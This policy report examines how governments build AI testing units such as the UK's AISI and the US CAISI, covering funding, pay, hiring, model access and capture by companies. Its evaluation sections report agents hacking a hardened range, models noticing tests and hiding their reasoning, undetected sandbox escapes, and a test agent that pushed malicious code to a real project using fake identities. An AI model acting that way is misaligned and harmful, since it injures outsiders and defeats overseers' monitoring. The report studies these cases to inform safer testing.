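A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would also allow salaries above the usual government limits. The draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license the private auditors who check AI companies. It would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats objected to this, and by mid-2026 its sponsors were trying to pass parts of the draft separately.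 In the Senate, S. 3952 would create a centre at NIST and extend the agency's special authority to hire technical experts through 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

After the June committee vote, H.R. 9363 still had to pass the full House and the Senate. If it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

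Writing the centre into law would help it recruit, since people are more willing to leave a good job for an institution that looks likely to last. It would not guarantee funding, because an authorisation only permits Congress to spend up to a certain amount, and a separate annual law decides how much the centre gets. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), for example, is still authorised by law but has had no budget for the past 30 years.

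### Budget

In mid-2026, AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its US counterpart, CAISI. The funding gap has since grown. Transformer counted $15 million for CAISI, including $5 million from a loan that covered the 2025 and 2026 financial years. The 2026 financial year ended on 30 September, and in November the Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. The staffing gap has probably grown too, because people have left CAISI and it has stopped hiring.

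These figures understate how far the United States is behind Britain in resources. On top of its £66 million a year, AISI has priority access to public supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion, according to UK AISI's *About* page. IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British institute as a share of total government spending. Testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so that is not a sensible target. IFP's own estimate of $84 million is more useful, and close to what Britain spends.

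Congress gave NIST $55 million for all its AI research and measurement in 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). For 2027, the White House has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), which is slightly more than IFP's figure. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14% overall. CAISI would then be growing quickly while most of the programmes around it were being cut, and they might be reluctant to lend it staff or equipment.

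IFP suggests several other funding sources, including NIST's general research funds, Commerce Department money for one-off investments, and fees from other agencies for testing. These could help for a year or so. But the unit needs to know its budget two or three years ahead, because it can't promise someone a three-year job with money that runs out in September. AISI advertises "long-term resourcing commitments" for much the same reason.

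IFP also supports a charitable foundation that could raise money for NIST from industry and philanthropists. This might work for fellowships or conferences, but a testing unit shouldn't need even small donations from the companies it tests.

### Pay

AISI pays most of its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, according to UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for researchers. It does this by adding a "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary:

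| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

On top of salary, the government pays 28.97% of base salary into the employee's pension, but nothing on the allowance. For someone at the top level, this comes to about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the allowance counted. The allowance lets AISI offer much higher pay without raising civil service grades, and it saves about £20,000 a year in pension costs for each person at the top level.

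One hundred technical staff at £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million a year in pay. Pension contributions would add £2.2 million and the employer's payroll tax about £2.1 million, bringing the total, excluding computing, to £18.8 million, or 28% of AISI's annual funding. The actual cost would be lower, because few teams employ only their most senior people. If the unit had 20 people at each of the five levels, all paid in the middle of their level's range, pay alone would come to £10.9 million.

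AI companies pay much more than AISI, which pays at most about $190,000 at recent exchange rates. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic commonly advertised research jobs in San Francisco with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares that could be worth more than the salary. AISI's maximum is almost the same as IFP's midpoint of $195,200 for the US centre's technical staff, but IFP thinks senior researchers and team leaders there would need to earn more.

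A government could afford to pay a few people much more than this. Raising the pay of ten of AISI's most senior researchers from £145,000 to £300,000 would cost about £1.6 million a year, or 2% of the institute's funding. The harder problem is political, because those ten people would earn far more than the prime minister. Governments already accept this for some public jobs, such as running large publicly owned companies. It makes sense to do the same for the two or three posts where a weak appointment would do the most damage, such as the head of cyber testing.

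For everyone else, the unit has to offer things that a company can't. In its notice, AISI promises early access to models from several companies, influence over government policy, research without pressure to make a product, and opportunities to publish. These are real attractions, but the unit will lose staff if companies stop sharing models or ministers stop listening to it.

### Hiring route

British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. This protects against ministers hiring their friends, but it is slow. Leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator that enforces these rules.

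Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. AISI approached it in 2024 and argued that its work was urgent and that the skills did not exist elsewhere in government. Together they tried out what the Commission calls "class approvals":

1. The Commission approves a type of job in advance and sets conditions on how AISI may fill it. The conditions include technical and behavioural interviews.
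2. AISI can then appoint a small number of people to jobs of that type without an open competition.
3. The Commission monitors these appointments to check that AISI is keeping to the conditions.
4. If AISI does, the Commission can let it make more of them.

The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts, and has since extended the approach to other organisations. It regards the scheme as a success, but it helped design the scheme and says little about how people hired this way have performed compared with those hired through open competitions.

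The main risk of hiring without a competition is that managers choose people they already know. In a field as small as frontier AI safety, many of those people will have worked at the same few companies and may share the same views. A unit can reduce this risk by putting someone from another department on every interview panel. It could also advertise each type of job publicly once a year, even if it fills some posts through a faster process.

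Nationality rules matter more in AI than in most government work because many leading researchers live outside their country of birth. AISI says it may be able to offer roles to applicants of any nationality. It requires basic security checks and strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check. CAISI accepts only US citizens and expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. Citizenship makes it easier to give someone access to classified tests. But much of the work, such as building software to run thousands of tests at once, doesn't involve secrets. For these jobs, the rule excludes many good engineers for little benefit.

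CAISI's more immediate problem is a hiring freeze. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered engineers, biologists and cyber experts federal jobs, guest positions and other ways to help. By 30 September 2026, the careers page listed six teams and said of each that it "is not hiring at this time". The page doesn't explain why. The team that studies how people use AI in practice still took part in a fellowship programme run by the National Academies. The freeze comes at a bad time, because the White House Accord, signed on 29 September, will probably produce more claims for the government to check.

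The US government also has a wider hiring problem. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) lists slow procedures, uncompetitive pay and low-prestige jobs among the barriers to bringing AI talent into government. The institute is close to the Trump administration, so the administration's allies see these problems too. The institute's proposals include a reserve of technical experts who could help the government without giving up their industry careers.

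### Fixed terms, secondments and keeping people

The UK's legal exception is meant for people who join for a fixed period. Fixed terms suit many AI researchers, who may be happy to spend two years in government but don't want a career there. They also bring in people who have recently worked with the newest models. The OTA also used temporary staff, to get expertise it needed only for a single study.

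Short stays mean the unit is always training new people. If 100 staff stay for two years on average, 50 leave every year, and the unit has to replace almost one a week. If each new person needs six months to learn the tests, the computers and how government works, about 25 of the 100 are still learning at any time. With an average stay of four years, that number falls to about 12. If someone in training is about half as productive as everyone else, lengthening the average stay from two years to four gives the unit the equivalent of six more fully trained people, and it may well be cheaper than hiring six more.

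Secondments are quicker to arrange because the person keeps their old job. AISI takes secondees, and its April 2024 agreement with its US counterpart allowed the two to exchange experts. IFP suggests that CAISI could borrow staff from other US agencies, universities and similar bodies, but doesn't think this would be enough to staff even a small version of the centre. Universities, intelligence agencies and foreign institutes are the best places to borrow from. Someone on secondment from an AI company still depends on that company for their next job, so they shouldn't test its models.

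A unit probably needs permanent staff in at least half of its technical posts. They should look after the test software, the records of earlier results and the relationships with intelligence agencies, because these are the hardest to rebuild after someone leaves. Temporary staff can bring in new methods. At the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), about 60% of researchers held permanent posts.

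People also leave when they cannot advance within the organisation. AISI has five pay levels for researchers, so they can earn more without becoming managers, but the scale stops at level 7. The unit could offer its best people a year at a university or an allied institute after three or four years of service, with a guaranteed job when they return. Some would not come back, but others would return with new skills and would not need six months to learn the basics.

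### Start-up or ordinary agency?

AISI describes itself as "a startup in the government", and CAISSI uses almost the same phrase. In practice this means a small organisation with technical leaders, few layers of management and permission to ignore some of the usual rules. The model clearly worked for AISI, which built a respectable research team in a year. An ordinary agency would probably have spent much of that year on hiring procedures.

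CAISI shows that calling a government unit a start-up does not by itself secure funding or stable leadership. It has strong technical staff, but it has little money, is not hiring at present, and has no permanent leader after one director was removed and another resigned. A private start-up can find another investor if the first loses interest, but a government unit usually has only one backer and can be out of favour with it for years.

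Ordinary agencies are slower, but they outlast the politicians who create them. They have lawyers, pay systems and secure buildings that a small unit would have to request or create. The GAO's technology team survived years of small and irregular budgets partly because it belonged to a much larger organisation that Congress needed.

Legal protection seems to matter less to a unit's survival than one might expect. AISI began under Rishi Sunak and has so far survived two changes of prime minister, including one change of governing party. The OTA, by contrast, had a statute, a bipartisan board and a good reputation, and Congress still closed it in a single budget. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that a unit's best protection is a powerful politician or department that would miss its work. An AI unit can earn that support by regularly helping a few important users, such as the cyber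 defence agency and the finance ministry, before it tries to serve everyone.

A government starting now should probably begin with the start-up model and pass a law establishing the unit within about three years. The law should define the unit's job, give its director a fixed term, and set its budget several years at a time. It should also protect the unit's special rules on pay and hiring, because a new host department is most likely to take those away. The best time to pass the law is soon after the unit has been publicly useful, when few politicians want to be seen opposing it.

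## Getting access to models and testing them

The most capable models usually stay on company servers, so a government that wants to test one needs either the company's agreement or a legal power to demand access. It then has to use that access to reach its own findings before the minister must decide.

### From announcement to finding

A pre-deployment evaluation, in which a government tests a model before the company releases it, should start well before the company announces anything. The two sides first agree who may use the model, who will see the results, what the government's testing unit may publish, and what happens if it finds something serious. These terms are hard to negotiate in the week before a launch. The agreement should also name the agencies outside the unit that will get the model, so that cyber defenders don't have to wait for access as they did in the US with Claude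 Mythos.

The company then supplies a version of the model, and the choice of version largely determines what the tests can show. A model with its safeguards on will refuse many dangerous tasks, so a unit that tests only this version will underestimate what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards or stole it. Tests with the safeguards off show more of the model's abilities but little about the risk from ordinary public use, so a unit needs both versions. AISI can have companies' cyber filters switched off for its tests, according to its *Incident Report*.

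A company can also keep changing a model after handing it over. OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and then launched the model with tighter safeguards, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Governments can check for such changes with little effort by repeating a few tests on the public version and asking the company to explain any difference.

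Testing agents takes time. In one AISI test, a typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra took almost 43 hours, so 12 runs one after another would take about three weeks. Running all 12 at once would cut this to a few days, if the unit had enough computers and the company allowed that much use. A unit that cuts runs short to save time will probably underestimate the model's capability, because AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured capability.

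The unit also needs a secure place to work. AISI runs agents in virtual machines, which are simulated computers isolated from its other systems. This protects the government from the model, but the company will also want to protect its secrets. When AISI and Anthropic investigated an incident in 2026, they agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full records, while a larger group could read versions without the sensitive details (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The same arrangement could work for ordinary tests.

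After a test, staff should read the records of what the model did, at least for surprising successes and failures, before anyone briefs a minister. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer through an unintended shortcut can get full marks without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. A bug in the test can also make a capable model fail.

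The unit then shares its findings with the company. If testers got around a safeguard, the company can fix the safeguard before release, which is a good reason for companies to cooperate. The company should be able to correct factual errors and point out trade secrets, but not to edit the conclusions. AISI and Anthropic handled this well after their investigation by publishing separate analyses on the same day.

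The public may have to wait for the government's results. OpenAI published its safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and AISI published its findings two weeks later. Ministers may have seen AISI's findings sooner, but until then outsiders had mostly the company's account.

### What a company can still withhold

By May 2026 the US testing centre had voluntary agreements with five developers. The first two, made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AISI also works voluntarily with both companies and has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

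Under an agreement like this, a company can in principle withhold anything. It can decline to submit a model, submit it too late for proper testing, or offer only the public version. In practice, AISI gets quite a lot of access. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the full chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts) of every model they analysed. But they did not establish whether Anthropic's training methods had caused the behaviour they were studying. That question was outside their scope, and answering it would have required detailed information about the training process.

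Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand a company's technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access or supplies misleading information.

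These powers still have gaps. The Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company can generally withhold an unreleased model from officials. It can also launch outside the EU first. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise a safety report before release, but a report does not let officials test the model. Article 92 does not mention versions without safeguards, and a company might spend months arguing that it need not supply one. Officials also have to know that something exists before they can ask for it.

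| Can the company withhold it? | Voluntary agreement | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model | Yes | Generally, until it goes on the EU market |
| A version without safeguards | Yes | Unclear from Article 92 |
| Its own test results | Yes | Not if the Commission needs them to check compliance |
| Source code | Yes | Not if the Commission justifies its request |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes, unless another law requires them | Not for models that pose EU-wide risks |

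Voluntary agreements therefore tend to give governments earlier access, while the EU's powers provide more reliable access once a model is on sale. A government could combine the two by legally requiring developers to submit their most capable models a few weeks before release and leaving the technical details to agreements. But companies might then do only what the law required. AISI already gets full chains of thought without such a law, so a badly written law could leave it with less access than it has now.

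### AISI's hardest simulated network

AISI tests agents' cyber skills by having them break into simulated computer networks, called ranges, on their own. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI warned at the time that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

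AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The range has much stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

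AISI gave three OpenAI models the goal of taking administrative control of the systems in the research part of the network. The models had no human help, no login credentials and no internet access. AISI had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the main results, and Zorz and Thesis9 add the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
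|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI calls this original security research and had not seen it on its earlier ranges.

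Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence despite the small sample. If the true success rate in these conditions were 78% or lower, a perfect score would happen at most about one time in twenty. The test is less useful for comparing the two Astra models, since both always succeeded and differed only in time and cost. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions.

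AISI lists several other limits:

- The results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on, as in public use.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users, unlike most company networks.
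- A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended.

The set-up error matters a lot to a minister who wants to know whether a model could break in from outside, because the models effectively started with a foothold in the network. AISI plans to fix this by testing attacks from outside and inside the network separately. The lack of defenders matters just as much, because a security team might well notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack.

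AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. That is a reasonable description of what the models can do on this range, but they might do worse against a real company, where defenders could stop them.

The test was still very useful. OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical". OpenAI says a model can reach that rating by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. AISI's results support the rating, and OpenAI did not design the test. An adviser could now tell the minister that, without safeguards, the model can very probably take over a hardened network of this size from a foothold inside it, but that nobody has shown whether it could do so undetected.

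Building the range accounted for most of the expense. If the average run cost about as much as the median, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs cost only about $2,000 in computing. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range and expected it to stay challenging for some time, but two models solved it the first time it was used. A unit should therefore start building its next range before any model solves the current one.

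### When a model suspects a test

Zero Energy measured what models can do when they try. It is harder to measure how they will behave when nobody is testing them, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Alignment evaluations check whether a model acts as its developers intend, including when it has an opportunity to break the rules. In an AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

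An invented example shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. A unit runs 500 test cases, and the model suspects a test in 96% of them. Only the other 20 cases can reveal the problem, so the unit would expect to see two violations and report a rate of 0.4%. If the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, its rate there would be 10%, which is 25 times higher. The unit would also have a 12% chance of seeing no violations.

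Nobody knows how large the effect is for real models, but it seems to exist. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that suspected they were in an alignment test generally did not attack. They think this may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Anthropic models. They also left GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

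When a model suspects it is being tested, its bad behaviour is still informative, though its good behaviour is much weaker evidence. Some models also say they are in a simulation during real use, so a model that misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real could do the same with a real customer. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has said it is in a simulation.

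More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026 AISI described putting an agent in an isolated test environment and trying to hide where it was. The agent still worked out that it was at AISI, identified one of the people running it, and worked out when the institute had done some of its research.

Evaluators rely mainly on a model's chain of thought to tell whether it suspects a test, and this method is becoming less reliable. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of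 thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

This makes even the 96% figure hard to compare over time. If the next model mentions a possible test in only half of cases, it may be less suspicious, or it may write down less of its reasoning.

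Results can also sound very different depending on which cases a unit counts. AISI had models try to get out of simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried to get out of the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it got out undetected in about 16% of its runs there. A minister should hear both the 45% and 16% figures, since 45% is more relevant if attackers can stop the model from refusing.

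### When the test itself causes trouble

In July 2026 an AISI test affected people who had nothing to do with it. AISI was comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had arranged for the companies' cyber filters to be switched off. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff found that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

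The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful. The behaviour began on 25 July, three days before anyone at AISI noticed.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The share of Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, about 21%, is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the model takes them.

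AISI's own choices contributed to the incident. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. These mistakes do not fully explain the incident, since some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

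In the later investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. They replayed the scenario in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. With all 16, the model still attacked in every sample they observed, although when they asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

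Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. But deciding to keep a test offline is not enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. An outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August because its first search missed the relevant records.

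A testing unit should probably adopt at least these rules before it runs its first dangerous test:

- Keep the internet off unless someone can justify turning it on for that particular test, and then allow only the sites the agent needs.
- Check from inside the test environment that the restrictions really work, and check again after every change.
- Watch each run live, with a system that can block an action and a person outside the test team who can stop everything.
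- Make sure the agent can solve the task by the intended route, and tell it clearly what is out of bounds.
- Design the environment on the assumption that the agent will ignore those instructions.
- Keep full records, search them for earlier incidents that nobody noticed, and decide in advance who will contact any outsiders affected.

AISI has now tightened its internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Restricting internet access makes tests less realistic, because the agent lacks tools that a real attacker would have, and the unit may underestimate what it can do. A unit can recover some realism by copying the necessary tools and websites into the test environment, which takes more work but puts no outsiders at risk.

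An incident can also leave a government without new test results. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most testing only around 1 October, about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had measured that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every five months. At that rate, it would have grown by about a third in those two months. A unit should therefore arrange in advance for an ally to run its most important tests on separate systems, without the same fault, if it has to stop.

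## Preventing capture by AI companies

A government testing unit depends heavily on the companies it tests. They supply the models, trained many of its staff, and will offer some of them their next job. This doesn't necessarily change what the unit reports, but it gives the companies several ways to influence the unit.

### What counts as capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a good policy isn't capture even if companies lobbied for it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broader definition, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That would include a company pointing out a bug in a government test, so the narrower definition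 is more useful here.

AISI and CAISI make no rules for companies, so the definition must be adapted. A testing unit is captured when company influence makes its findings, warnings or choice of questions systematically more helpful to industry than the evidence justifies. "Systematically" matters because every unit makes errors, and a few will favour a company by chance.

Alarming findings can also help AI companies. In the classic theory of capture, established firms want strict rules because these keep newcomers out. A unit influenced by the big closed labs might therefore exaggerate the danger of downloadable models. But most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were more worried about weak regulation, or none.

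### Five routes

The easiest form of capture to understand is financial. David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", sold some of his technology holdings, including xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI (Michigan Public, 2025). He was allowed to work on AI policy anyway under what Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics, called "sham ethics waivers". Financial ties can also be indirect. The UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest on its AI panel after an investigation into the panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*).

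The prospect of a job at an AI company can influence officials while they are still in government, and hoping for an offer leaves no written record. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, stepped down in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments", according to Fortune (2026). Governments also recruit from AI companies. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the same body, but chose someone else before his hiring was complete, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Neither case shows that anyone favoured a company.

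A company can also control what the unit sees. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in early September 2026. Later that month AISI missed out on new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The second case is poor evidence of company pressure because the White House had reportedly asked the companies to wait until US authorities had tested the models, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI has since tested pre-release models from both companies, but its staff now know what losing access would be like.

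Agenda-setting is influence over which questions the government asks. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect set the agenda for regulation. AISI grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. Their advice was useful, and they were right about the pace, but three companies may have helped to shape what a government institute worries about.

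Shared outlook is the hardest form of capture to detect, because the people involved sincerely believe what they say. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about a small group at a conference who were all very critical of corporate influence. The researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. Companies can benefit from a shared outlook without changing anyone's mind, by supporting people who already agree with them.

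It can be hard to tell whether officials support a company's preferred policies because of financial ties or because they already agreed with them. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes a White House adviser who used a little-known law to bring in staff. Both the adviser and the staff had ties to a nonprofit whose funder was a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Critics call this a conflict of interest, but the staff may have already held these views, and the nonprofit may have valued them for that reason.

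### Two studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly about US policy on general-purpose AI. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people or groups from US civil society, and four from European and British think tanks. They left out anyone who worked for a company developing such models. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways industry might influence policy, asked them to add any that were missing, and asked which mattered most for AI. Two of the team coded the transcripts separately and rarely disagreed.

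| Mechanism | Interviews that identified it as important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture, such as steering research through funding | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts | 9 |
| Status, or deference to experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
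| Information overload | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |
| Revolving door, group identity, relationship networks, media capture, capture of private regulators, public relations | 3 to 7 each |

Experts raised the revolving door, in which people move between government and industry, less often than one might expect. Some said it was not yet a major problem. Others expected it to grow once governments had rules to enforce, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them.

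These counts reflect what 17 sets of well-informed interviewees believed in early 2024. The sample was not random, and showing people a list may have prompted some answers. No interviewee was listed as working in a government testing unit. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The team selected the other 75, all Reuters stories from around the time of three global AI summits, from more than 24,000 search results. They found 249 instances in 89 of the articles. Apart from mechanisms involving public debate, the most common category was evasion of the law, such as ignoring privacy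 or copyright rules.

Two people read each article separately. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, agreed on at least one in another 44, and agreed on none in the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This is a reasonable way to reach a final list, but their initial disagreement shows how hard capture is to recognise, even for people who have spent months defining it.

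The results also depend a lot on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. For revolving doors, the figures were 24% and 5%. The list is also broad. It includes "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", which companies routinely do without necessarily gaining anything.

Neither study can show whether companies changed a government's decision, because interviews and news stories rarely reveal what officials would have decided otherwise. Birhane and colleagues say they make no causal claims, but they want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They may be right, but a count of mechanisms in the news is weak evidence that capture is an emergency.

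### Does the next job change the decision?

Other fields offer better evidence on careers, because researchers can compare how officials treated a future employer with how they treated everyone else. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann made this comparison in 2018 for US patent examiners, some of whom leave to join law firms that file patent applications. Examiners granted over 10% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. Inventors later cited these patents less often, which suggests the examiners had approved weaker applications.

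However, a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, for private law firms had, if anything, been tougher enforcers while there. The study covered 336 lawyers and 284 cases about misleading company accounts from 1990 to 2007. It judged toughness by measures such as the money the lawyers recovered and whether they named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers based in Washington were a partial exception, with some signs of softer enforcement.

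Officials trying to impress their next employer would explain both results. A law firm that files patents likes an examiner who grants them, while a firm that defends companies in court wants someone who knows how to win a case. Neither study measured officials' motives directly, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

AI testers are probably more like the securities lawyers when they attack a model. The Star reported that AISI's red team, which looks for ways around safeguards, got past those on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours in spring 2026. Results like that get people hired. Going easy on a company is more likely to help a tester's job prospects when the unit has to decide how serious a flaw is, how to word a summary, or whether to advise a delay. A unit that can't keep job-seekers away from all its work should at least keep them away from those judgments.

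Japan's nuclear regulator is a well-known case of capture through knowledge. In 2012, a commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded that the industry had in effect captured the regulator. It called the previous year's Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner. The regulators had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, but they didn't make TEPCO fix the problem. The main safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the agency knew less about the plants than the companies did.

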